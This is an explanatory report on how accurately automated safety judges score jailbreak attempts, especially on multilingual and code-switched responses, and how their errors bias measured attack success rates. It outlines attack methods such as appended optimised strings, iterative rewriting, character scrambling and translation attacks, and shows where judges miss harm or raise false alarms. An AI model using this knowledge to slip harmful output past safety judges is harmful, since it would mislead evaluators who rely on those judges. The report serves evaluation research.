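# How reliable automated safety judges are on multilingual and mixed-language outputs, and how their errors bias measured attack success

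## How automated judges score attacks, and what mixed-language output is

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past that training. Researchers, companies and government institutes test models to learn how often jailbreaks work, and a single study can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, more than people can read. Testers therefore usually use a judge, an automated procedure that labels each response as harmful or not. Some judges are a few lines of code, and others are language models. The accuracy of a published figure for how safe a model is in Korean or Kiswahili depends on how accurately the judge labels text in that language.

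### From harmful request to attack success rate

In a jailbreak test, the tester applies an attack to each request in a list of harmful requests. Some attacks append a string of characters that a search procedure has tuned against the model, others reword the request to make it more persuasive, and others translate it into another language or write it in a mixture of languages. The judge then gives each of the model's responses a verdict, and the tester uses the verdicts to calculate the attack success rate (ASR). *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) defines ASR as the fraction of attempts that induce a model to fulfil a prohibited request. If the judge flags 60 out of 300 responses, the measured ASR is 20%. The true ASR is the figure that correct labels would give.

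Testers define a successful attack in different ways. Davis and colleagues require the response to supply what the request asked for. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, a study of attacks that mix up to ten languages, counted any unsafe response that violated ethical, legal or safety guidelines. An abusive reply that doesn't answer the request could count as a success under the second definition but not the first. Neither definition should count a harmless deflection, a response that neither refuses nor fulfils the request, often because the model did not understand it. For example, the model might only remark on which languages the user is writing in.

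### What each kind of judge takes as input

The simplest judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it does not begin with a block message or error from the model's provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and is at least ten characters long. This rule uses only the response, not the request. It is free to run, always gives the same verdict on the same response, and was fast enough for the study's roughly 215,000 responses.

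In a mild example from Davis and colleagues, a model is asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and responds with a warning to keep detergent away from them. The warning does not open with a stock refusal phrase, so a keyword judge that checks only the opening words records a successful attack. The opposite error occurs when a response apologises and then supplies the harmful detail, a combination that Yoo and colleagues observed in their tests. A keyword judge matches the apology and records a refusal. If the judge's list of refusal phrases is entirely in English, a polite refusal in Korean matches none of them and counts as a successful attack, as does a deflection in any language.

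A moderation classifier is a model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies use these classifiers mainly as filters in live products, and researchers also use them to score attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which labels the user's request, from response moderation, which labels the response given the request. To serve as a judge, a classifier must do response moderation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual classifier that takes only the prompt as input. Its verdict on a harmful request would be the same whether the tested model refused or complied, so it cannot measure ASR.

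Other classifiers take more input. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), BeaverDam labels a response together with its prompt, while WildGuard detects malicious intent in the prompt, risk in the response, and refusals. A recent multilingual classifier from NVIDIA, which Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, takes a user's prompt and optionally a response, a written policy on what to permit, or both. The classifier needs the prompt for context, since "yes, twice a day" is harmless or harmful depending on the question. But Lek and colleagues warn that a classifier can base its verdict on alarming words in the prompt when it should judge the response. It may then label a good refusal unsafe.

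A prompted judge is a general language model with written grading instructions, which may be a single question or a rubric. It normally receives both the request and the response. The rubric from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, covers whether the tested model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was, and yields a score between 0 and 1. The original rubric does not define which scores count as a success, so Davis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5.

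Prompted judges can count a response as an answer when it only covers a related topic. In another example from Davis and colleagues, the request asks about mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The response begins with "Certainly" but explains how to investigate a break-in to one's own wallet, and the judge labeled it a successful jailbreak. Davis and colleagues propose withholding the request at first. One model call infers from the response alone what question its content would answer, and later calls compare that inferred question with the real request and with similar decoys. The response can count as a success only if the inferred question wins most of the comparisons.

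### Code-switching, script mixing, romanised text and low-resource languages

Code-switching means alternating between two or more languages within one text or utterance, as in "I'll call you mañana, after the partido." Some linguists reserve the term for switches between sentences and call switches inside a clause code-mixing. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) explain this distinction in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* but note that many writers ignore it. In this report, code-switching covers both. In the example above, English is the matrix language, which supplies the grammar, and Spanish is the embedded language, which contributes individual words.

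Script mixing is the use of more than one writing system in a text. The Japanese phrase "AI に関する記事" (an article about AI) contains two Latin letters, but a Japanese reader would hardly consider it a switch into English. The English and Spanish sentence above switches languages but stays in one alphabet. Software that looks for foreign characters would therefore flag the Japanese phrase and miss the bilingual sentence.

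Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. Hindi speakers typing आप कैसे हैं ("how are you") on a phone often write "aap kaise hain". Spellings vary, and the last word might also appear as "hai" or "hein". Gupta and colleagues point out that this variation complicates tokenisation, the step in which a language model cuts text into the short units it processes. A judge whose training data contained Hindi only in its own script may have seen little that resembles romanised Hindi.

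A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) classes Farsi as low-resource because language technology for it remains scarce, even though more than 60 million people speak it natively.

### Mixed prompts and mixed responses

A model may answer a mixed-language prompt in a single language. Yoo and colleagues wrote attack prompts that combined as many as ten languages, and the models tended to respond only in English. A keyword judge scoring those responses processed ordinary English text. A classifier or prompted judge that also takes the prompt would still have had mixed text in its input, but the response it had to label was in English. An experiment with code-switched attacks can therefore show a great deal about the tested model but almost nothing about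 how well judges score code-switched responses.

One of several ways mixed responses arise is drift, where a model fails to stay in the language the user wants. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this failure "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. Given a prompt in Arabic, a model may respond entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or drop single foreign words into Arabic sentences. Only the last two produce a mixed response. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "confusion point" for the position where the text changes language. A response can also drift into a related language, such as from Cantonese into Mandarin. Vij and colleagues found mixed-language output in eight of the nine non-English languages they tested. Marchisio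 and colleagues treat language confusion as an error and distinguish it from natural code-switching, but a judge has to label the response correctly in either case.

A model may also copy the user's way of writing. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless prompts that mix Korean and English, such as a question about warm-up sets before exercise. The language of the response tended to follow surface features of the prompt, including the ratio of Latin to Korean letters and the language of the last word. The study did not count technical terms carried over from the prompt as mistakes, since a bilingual user may well want them kept.

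Translation attacks are a third source. The attacker puts the request into a language in which the model's refusal training may be weaker, or asks in English for an answer in that language. The response can then mix languages. Oh and colleagues found that a model may introduce its answer in the language of the instruction ("Here is the revised draft") and write the content in another, so they had to separate the two parts before checking the language. In a jailbreak test, a model could similarly put an English disclaimer above an answer in Telugu. A judge that works well only in English would then have to base its score mostly on the disclaimer.

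### Counting a judge's errors

Testers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels they accept as true, which in practice come from people. As a made-up example, suppose human readers and a judge have labelled the same 200 responses.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

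For example, a judge might flag 40 of 50 truly harmful responses and 15 of 150 truly harmless ones. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful responses it flags, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses it passes, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags, or 10%. Its precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, which is 40 of 55, or 73%. Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 0.76 for this judge.

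A judge's precision depends on how common harmful responses are. If only 10 of the 200 responses were harmful, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 of them along with 19 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 30%.

Missed harm lowers the measured ASR and makes a model look safer than it is, while false alarms have the opposite effect. In the table, the measured ASR of 27.5% is close to the true ASR of 25% only because 10 misses offset most of the 15 false alarms. If the judge catches just 20 of 50 harmful responses in another language and raises the same 15 false alarms, the measured ASR drops to 17.5%, and the model appears safer in that language although it behaved no better.

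Some testers risk undercounting successful attacks to avoid overcounting them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the benchmark JailbreakBench chose a judge with a relatively low false-positive rate, knowing that this might lower the success rates of all attacks.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies report how often a judge and a human agree, but this raw agreement rate can make a poor judge look accurate. If humans label 5 of 200 responses harmful and the judge flags 5 different ones, they still agree on the other 190, or 95%, even though the judge missed every harmful response.

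Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Both raters in the example say "harmless" 97.5% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then −0.03, which is no better than chance; perfect agreement would give 1. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and graded scales.

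Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most items fall into one category. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who agreed on 88% of 60 dogs' eyes but had a kappa of only 0.18, because nearly every eye fell into the same category. When the researchers rebalanced the categories and kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, recommend a different statistic for this reason. A judge could have a lower kappa in Malay than in English only because harmful responses were rarer in the Malay sample, so the table of counts is more informative than any single coefficient.

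### Two meanings of calibration

Judge calibration means measuring a judge's errors against human labels so that testers can interpret or correct its figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled.

Probability calibration is a narrower property that applies only to judges that output a probability with or instead of a verdict. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 responses an 80% chance of being harmful, about 80 of them should be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) computes it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps,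 with larger bins counting for more. Good calibration helps a tester set the threshold for a "harmful" verdict and trade missed harm against false alarms. Lek and colleagues caution that a classifier can be accurate and still overconfident. A keyword judge outputs no probabilities, but a tester can still check its verdicts against human labels to estimate how often it errs in each direction.

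## How judge errors change a measured attack success rate

Judges can miss harm only in harmful responses and raise false alarms only on harmless ones, so the bias in a measured ASR depends on the attack's true success rate as well as the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Epidemiologists faced the same problem when estimating how common a disease was from an imperfect test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, trace one standard correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

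### The misclassification equation

Take all the responses in a test and split them by their correct labels. The harmful ones make up a share equal to the true ASR, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The harmless ones make up the rest, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two kinds of flag gives the measured ASR:

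measured ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for jailbreak tests that score one response per request. For the judge in the earlier table, correct flags contribute 20 percentage points and false alarms 7.5, for a measured ASR of 27.5%. The equation gives an average, so the result of a small test will differ from it by chance.

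The measured ASR equals the judge's false-positive rate if the model never complies, and the judge's sensitivity if it always complies. With a false-positive rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 60%, the measured ASR will on average fall between 15% and 60%, whatever the model does.

Between those extremes there is one true ASR at which the judge's figure is correct. The measured ASR minus the true ASR is

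(1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR) − (1 − sensitivity) × true ASR

The first part is false alarms as a share of all responses, and the second is misses. They cancel when

true ASR = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

Below this crossing point, there are enough harmless responses that false alarms outnumber misses, so the judge overstates the ASR, while above it the judge understates the ASR. Lee and colleagues derive the same threshold for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so the crossing point is 75%. A safety judge that flags 30% of harmless responses and misses 10% of harmful ones would overstate the ASR of any attack whose true ASR is below 75%.

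In a sample that humans have labelled, the bias is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by the number of responses. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, includes an audit of 400 prompt-response pairs that GPT-4o had judged. The auditors found 33 harmful responses that the judge had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. The judge mislabelled 12% of the sample, but the false alarms offset some of the misses, so it understated the share of harmful responses by 4.5 points. The sample was stratified, so this figure may not hold for the whole benchmark.

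### One judge, two languages

In an invented example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in language A, but a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.85 in language B. Its errors cancel out, making the measured attack success rate equal the true rate, only when the true rate is about 33% in A and 27% in B.

| True ASR in the language | Measured ASR in A | Measured ASR in B |
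|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 17.3% |
| 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 37.5% |

Suppose the true ASR is 5% in both languages and the tester collects 2,000 responses in each. In B, 100 responses are harmful. The judge flags 60 of them, along with 285 of the 1,900 harmless ones, which gives a measured ASR of 17.3%. More than four fifths of the flagged responses are false alarms. A reader who compares this with the 9.3% measured in the other language would conclude that the model is nearly twice as easy to jailbreak in B, although the true rates are equal.

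A stronger attack reverses the apparent difference between the languages. When the true ASR is 50% in both, missed harm has the largest effect on the measurement, and the model looks ten points safer in B. The two measured rates are equal only when the true ASR is 25%. Two research teams using the same judge on the same model could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which language is more dangerous if one used a weak attack and the other a strong one.

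Judge errors can also shrink or reverse a real difference between languages. If the true ASR is 20% in A and 40% in B, the measured rates are 22% and 33%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11. If the true rates are 50% in A and 60% in B, the measured rates are 47.5% and 42%, and the model appears safer in B even though attacks succeed more often there.

### When a gap survives and when it reverses

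If the judge has the same error rates in both languages, the comparison is much safer. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant false-alarm term and leaves

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives this result and identifies the factor as Youden's J, a common summary of how well a diagnostic test works. If the judge has language A's error rates in both languages, J is 0.85 and a true gap of 20 points is measured as 17. If it has language B's rates in both, J is 0.45 and the measured gap is 9. The measured gap has the same direction as the true gap as long as J is above zero. A judge that flags responses at random has a J of zero, so it shows no gap.

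Judge errors shrink the measured gap between languages but not the random variation in the sample, so a study using a judge with a J of 0.45 needs roughly five times as many responses as one using a perfect judge to detect the same difference. A study that finds "no significant difference between languages" may have missed a real difference because its judge was weak.

Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a gap between two systems' measured ASRs or reverse a real one, and a check of overall accuracy won't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. Most of its errors are therefore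 false alarms on the first system and misses on the second.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that bias in a comparison follows the difference in signed error between the groups, and cites epidemiological work on this going back to 1954. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations that measure bias as the estimated odds ratio divided by the true one, so 1 means no bias. With perfect specificity, a test that was more sensitive in vaccinated people (97.5% against 92.5%) gave a median bias of 1.09. Swapping the two sensitivities gave 0.96, so the direction of the error depended on which group the test was more sensitive in. When specificity was 99%, the bias always made the vaccine look less effective than it was, and it reached 1.38 in the worst scenario.

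Reversals also occur with real judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the first judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points less accurate in the second's. Both judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For the first judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The judges graded correctness rather than harm, and the groups were models rather than languages, but the arithmetic would be the same for an English and a Kiswahili test set.

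### Reading the bias off a labelled sample

Benchmark papers often report a judge's precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) without its specificity. On a single labelled set, those two numbers are enough to find the bias. Recall divides the judge's correct flags by the true number of successes, and precision divides them by the number the judge counted, so the correct flags cancel in the ratio:

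measured ASR / true ASR = recall / precision

A judge overstates the ASR on that set if its recall is higher than its precision, and understates it if its recall is lower. In the earlier table, recall was 80% and precision was 73%, a ratio of about 1.1, which matches the ratio of the measured ASR (27.5%) to the true ASR (25%).

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studies how the time frame and language of a request affect a model's safety. Two experts checked 270 of the judge's verdicts and found that its precision was 94.4% and that it missed 26 harmful responses. The study lists a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. The counts show that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The false positives partly offset the misses, so the judge reported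 roughly 92% of the true number of successes.

The study concludes that its success rates are conservative lower bounds. That holds for its sample, in which about 72% of responses were harmful. But if a judge mislabels harmful and harmless responses at about the same rate, its errors cancel out only when about half of the responses are harmful. If its error rates stayed the same, the judge would overstate the ASR for any model, language or phrasing where the true figure was well below half.

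Precision changes with the true ASR, so the ratio of measured to true ASR applies only to the set of responses it was calculated from. For invented language A, the ratio is 1.85 when the true ASR is 5% and 0.95 when it is 50%. A tester who takes the precision from a benchmark where half the responses are harmful and applies it to a well-defended model will badly underestimate the share of flagged responses that are false alarms.

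Some researchers multiply the measured ASR by precision to remove false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges on English attack outputs, does this using human labels for responses that a judge had flagged. Humans did not label the responses the judge had passed, so the audit cannot measure how much harm the judge missed. The corrected figure equals sensitivity times the true ASR, so it is a lower bound on the true ASR. It can still mislead comparisons between languages. If the true ASR is 50% in both invented languages, the corrected figures are 45% in A and 30% in B. B still looks safer because the judge misses more of its harmful responses.

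### Counting a success if any response is flagged

Many tests give the attacker several tries at each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Every extra try is another chance for a false alarm. If the model never produces anything harmful, and false alarms on different responses are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K tries is

1 − specificity^K

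| Responses per request | Measured ASR in A, no real harm | Measured ASR in B, no real harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 19% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, a judge makes a perfectly safe model appear to fail on two requests in five after ten tries. The difference between the languages also grows, from 10 points to 40. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even a 1% false-positive rate produces a measured ASR of 39.5% after 50 tries with no real successes.

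The tries can be in different languages, and one attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested keeps the best-scoring response from four. When the tries mix languages, most false alarms come from the language in which the judge has the lowest specificity. One harmless response in each of the two invented languages would produce a false success 19% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.85), and most of those false successes would come from B.

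Extra tries also raise the true ASR. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries, so comparing tests with different numbers of tries is misleading even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first had drawn 392 responses per request and the second had drawn one. They also sent unmodified requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B at a high randomness setting. After 50 tries per request, their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

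More tries also give the judge more chances to catch real harm, so as K grows, misses matter less and false alarms matter more. A judge that understates the ASR on single responses may therefore overstate it on the best of ten. Validation should copy the whole procedure, including the number of tries.

How much false alarms inflate the measured success rate depends on how often the model gives harmful responses. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 responses that a judge had flagged. Precision was 59% for flags on single responses and 54% for flags that were the only one among many tries, the cases most likely to be false alarms. Even so, false alarms in the study often distorted the results of repeated sampling less than those of single responses, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses and would have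 counted as successes without the false alarm. The formula above describes the worst case, in which the model never gives a harmful response.

### Where independence fails

The formula also assumes that false alarms on different responses are independent. Responses to the same request tend to be similar, so a judge that misreads one will probably misread others. For a given average false-positive rate, this clustering reduces the inflation in measured ASR. Suppose a judge with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flagged every response to one request in twenty and no others. The measured ASR would then stay at 5% however many tries the attacker had. If the judge instead wrongly flagged 10% of responses to half the requests and none to the rest, ten tries would give a measured ASR of 33%, rather than the formula's 40%.

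Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, offers evidence that judges' errors concentrate on particular responses, although the evidence comes from mathematics rather than safety. A third of the wrong answers to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges. Such shared errors also limit what a tester can gain from a majority vote of several judges. Voting lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found this on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions.

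Independence can fail in the other direction when the attack uses the judge. GCG-REINFORCE, one of the methods *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined, uses a judge's verdicts to search for better prompts. The search may then favor prompts that elicit text the judge wrongly flags, so false alarms accumulate faster than the formula predicts. Using a different judge for the final score reduces this risk, but the problem remains where both judges wrongly flag the same text.

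### Why error rates drift

So far we have assumed that the judge has one sensitivity and one specificity per language. Medical researchers have long known that these figures change from one population to another, which they call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. One reason is that the mix of easy and difficult cases changes.

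A judge's sensitivity is likewise an average over obvious and subtle harm. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on generated messages and conversations about topics such as fraud and bullying. The service caught 93.6% of overt harm and 88.2% of subtle harm. It wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless single messages and 3.1% of harmless conversations. A model that gives subtler or longer answers will therefore change the judge's error rates, even if the judge itself stays the same.

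The attack also affects this mix. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which append nonsense characters may produce confused responses, which judges may wrongly flag more often than fluent refusals. In an earlier study they cite, the judge flagged responses that contained only a technical marker, and the researchers had to filter these out. An attack that mainly confuses the model could then outrank one that elicits less text but more real harm.

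Judge errors also vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for compliance, an error that was rare on other models. In *SITO*, the service caught 93.6% of harmful texts written by Claude, 89.5% of those by Gemini and 67.9% of those by Qwen, though the last figure is based on only 28 texts. More capable models may also be harder to judge. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers to programming problems passed imperfect tests more often.

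These effects interact, so a tester can't measure each one separately and add them up. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and up to 58% on a larger Gemma model's. Guessing would have scored 50%. All the responses were harder to judge than usual because another judge had already flagged them, but plain requests were among the hardest cases for Llama's responses and considerably easier for Gemma's.

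Language can change a judge's error rates in two ways. The judge may interpret the language less well, or it may receive a different mix of responses. Suppose a model mostly refuses in English but often produces confused deflections in a low-resource language. If the judge mislabels deflections as harmful more often than refusals, its specificity will be lower in the low-resource language even if it interprets both languages equally well. Translating the responses into English before judging would help with the first problem but not the second.

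The size and direction of the change vary by system. *SITO* found a false-positive rate of 1.3% in English and 4.3% in Ukrainian, with overlapping margins of error. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five moderation systems on hate speech and similar-looking harmless text in several languages. No system kept both its false flags and its misses below 20% in any language. For one system, languages with more false flags tended to have fewer misses (correlation −0.91). In the invented example, by contrast, the judge makes more of both errors in B. If a judge flags both harmful and harmless text less often in one language, models will look safer in that language at every true ASR.

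None of these studies measured judge errors on code-switched responses to attacks. *SITO* comes closest because its texts include Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, but they are sample messages and conversations rather than a model's answers to harmful requests. Code-switched responses can range from a single borrowed word to an even split between languages. A judge's error rate may vary along that range, and a single figure for "code-switched text" would average over those differences.

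The misclassification equation still holds for each combination of judge, attack, model and language if the error rates come from that combination, but using rates from another combination is risky. Lee and colleagues' method inverts the equation to recover the true ASR. It allows the ASR to differ between the calibration set and the test set, but assumes the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler tried this correction on the biology questions with one shared set of error rates for both models, and it made the reversal worse. Gemma was truly ahead, but the corrected results put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other.

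## Human-labelled audits of judges on English attack outputs

Judges make many errors even in English, and those errors are the baseline for comparing languages. The human-labelled audits below mostly used English requests and responses, and none reports results for code-switched responses. One audit found that judges were barely better than guessing, while others found that they agreed with people more than 90% of the time. Much of that difference comes from which responses the researchers chose to label.

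### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, is the largest of these audits. Its researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the benchmark HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five types of attack:

- plain requests, sampled repeatedly
- GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request
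- GCG-REINFORCE, which guides that search with a judge's verdicts
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which scrambles characters at random and draws up to 10,000 responses per request

A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored every output, and people labelled only responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses, and hired annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272. When the researchers rechecked 90 of the annotators' assignments, the two groups agreed on harmful versus harmless 95% of the time.

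Of the 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge flagged, people labelled 1,437 (22%) harmful, so 78% of the judge's flags in this sample were false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages and reports 78% as the harmful share.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

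Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

These errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before counting an attack as successful, because a single flag on a Best-of-N output is weak evidence of harm.

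### What the filter hides

The coin-flip figure describes hard cases, because the StrongREJECT filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, before labelling. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, and a judge is 98% accurate on the 800 that are obvious refusals and 50% accurate on the 200 that are confusing. An audit could truthfully report 88% accuracy if it covered all the responses, or 50% if it covered only the confusing ones.

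Judges can do much better than chance even when refusals are left out. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested judges on JailMeter-Eva, a labelled dataset that excludes refusals, and StrongREJECT agreed with people on 93.0% of it. The dataset's unbalanced classes inflate accuracy, but StrongREJECT's F1 was still 85.0%. Testing judges only on responses that a judge has already flagged is much harsher, because this concentrates that judge's false alarms, and similar judges are likely to make the same mistakes.

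The result is still a serious warning about precision, but it doesn't measure how many harmful responses were missed, because the researchers didn't label unflagged responses. They expected nearly all of those to be harmless.

Even a tiny rate of missed harm can matter when an attack produces millions of responses. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) drew four million responses from Qwen 2.5 3B in a Best-of-N test. The researchers labelled 500 of them, including some that both judges, Granite and HarmBench's classifier, had passed. Only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. Granite's result supports the warning about Best-of-N.

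However, 3 of the 96 clearly labelled responses that neither judge had flagged were harmful. Across all 3.8 million unflagged responses, that rate implies about 120,000 missed harmful ones, while the two judges together caught fewer than 30,000. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could be a third as large, and many of the missed responses may answer requests already counted as successful attacks.

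The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also depend on its definition of harm. Annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted a 3, partial compliance with significant caveats, as harmful. They assessed whether the model intended to comply, so malicious code that would not run could still count. If they had required usable content, fewer of the flagged responses would have been labelled harmful, and the StrongREJECT judge's precision would have been even lower. Some of the measured error may also come from judges applying a different definition of harm.

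### Panels of judges can share the same errors

A natural remedy is to use several judges and trust them when they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement with a Judge Concordance score. If p is the share of judges that flag a response, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. The researchers compared average concordance with average accuracy for each of the 100 requests and found no reliable relationship. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

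JudgeStressTest, one of two datasets the researchers also released, contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. To check whether such responses would also be hard for new judges, they held out each judge in turn and tested it on the responses that the other three all mislabelled. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on those responses. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

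ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. That figure may be too high because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. A tester who uses only these requests also learns less about the harms that are hard to judge.

Agreement between judges is more informative when the sample includes easy responses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, labelled 1,200 responses from 15 small models, including many that judges had passed. When the classifiers WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed, they were right 91% to 95% of the time. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time. A tester could send disagreements to human readers first, but would still need to check some of the cases where the classifiers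 agreed.

### The same 596 responses, from 3% to 53%

Some judges err mainly by missing harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on the 596 responses in HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. By that standard, 45% were harmful. The last two columns below are calculated from Gao's figures and the recall-to-precision ratio.

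| Judge | Precision | Recall | Recall / precision | Measured ASR (true ASR 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 3% |

The classifier overstates the ASR by about a sixth. Multiplying its figure by its precision gives 44%, close to the true value. The same correction moves the Qwen2.5-7B figure from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true value, because that judge errs mainly by missing harmful outputs.

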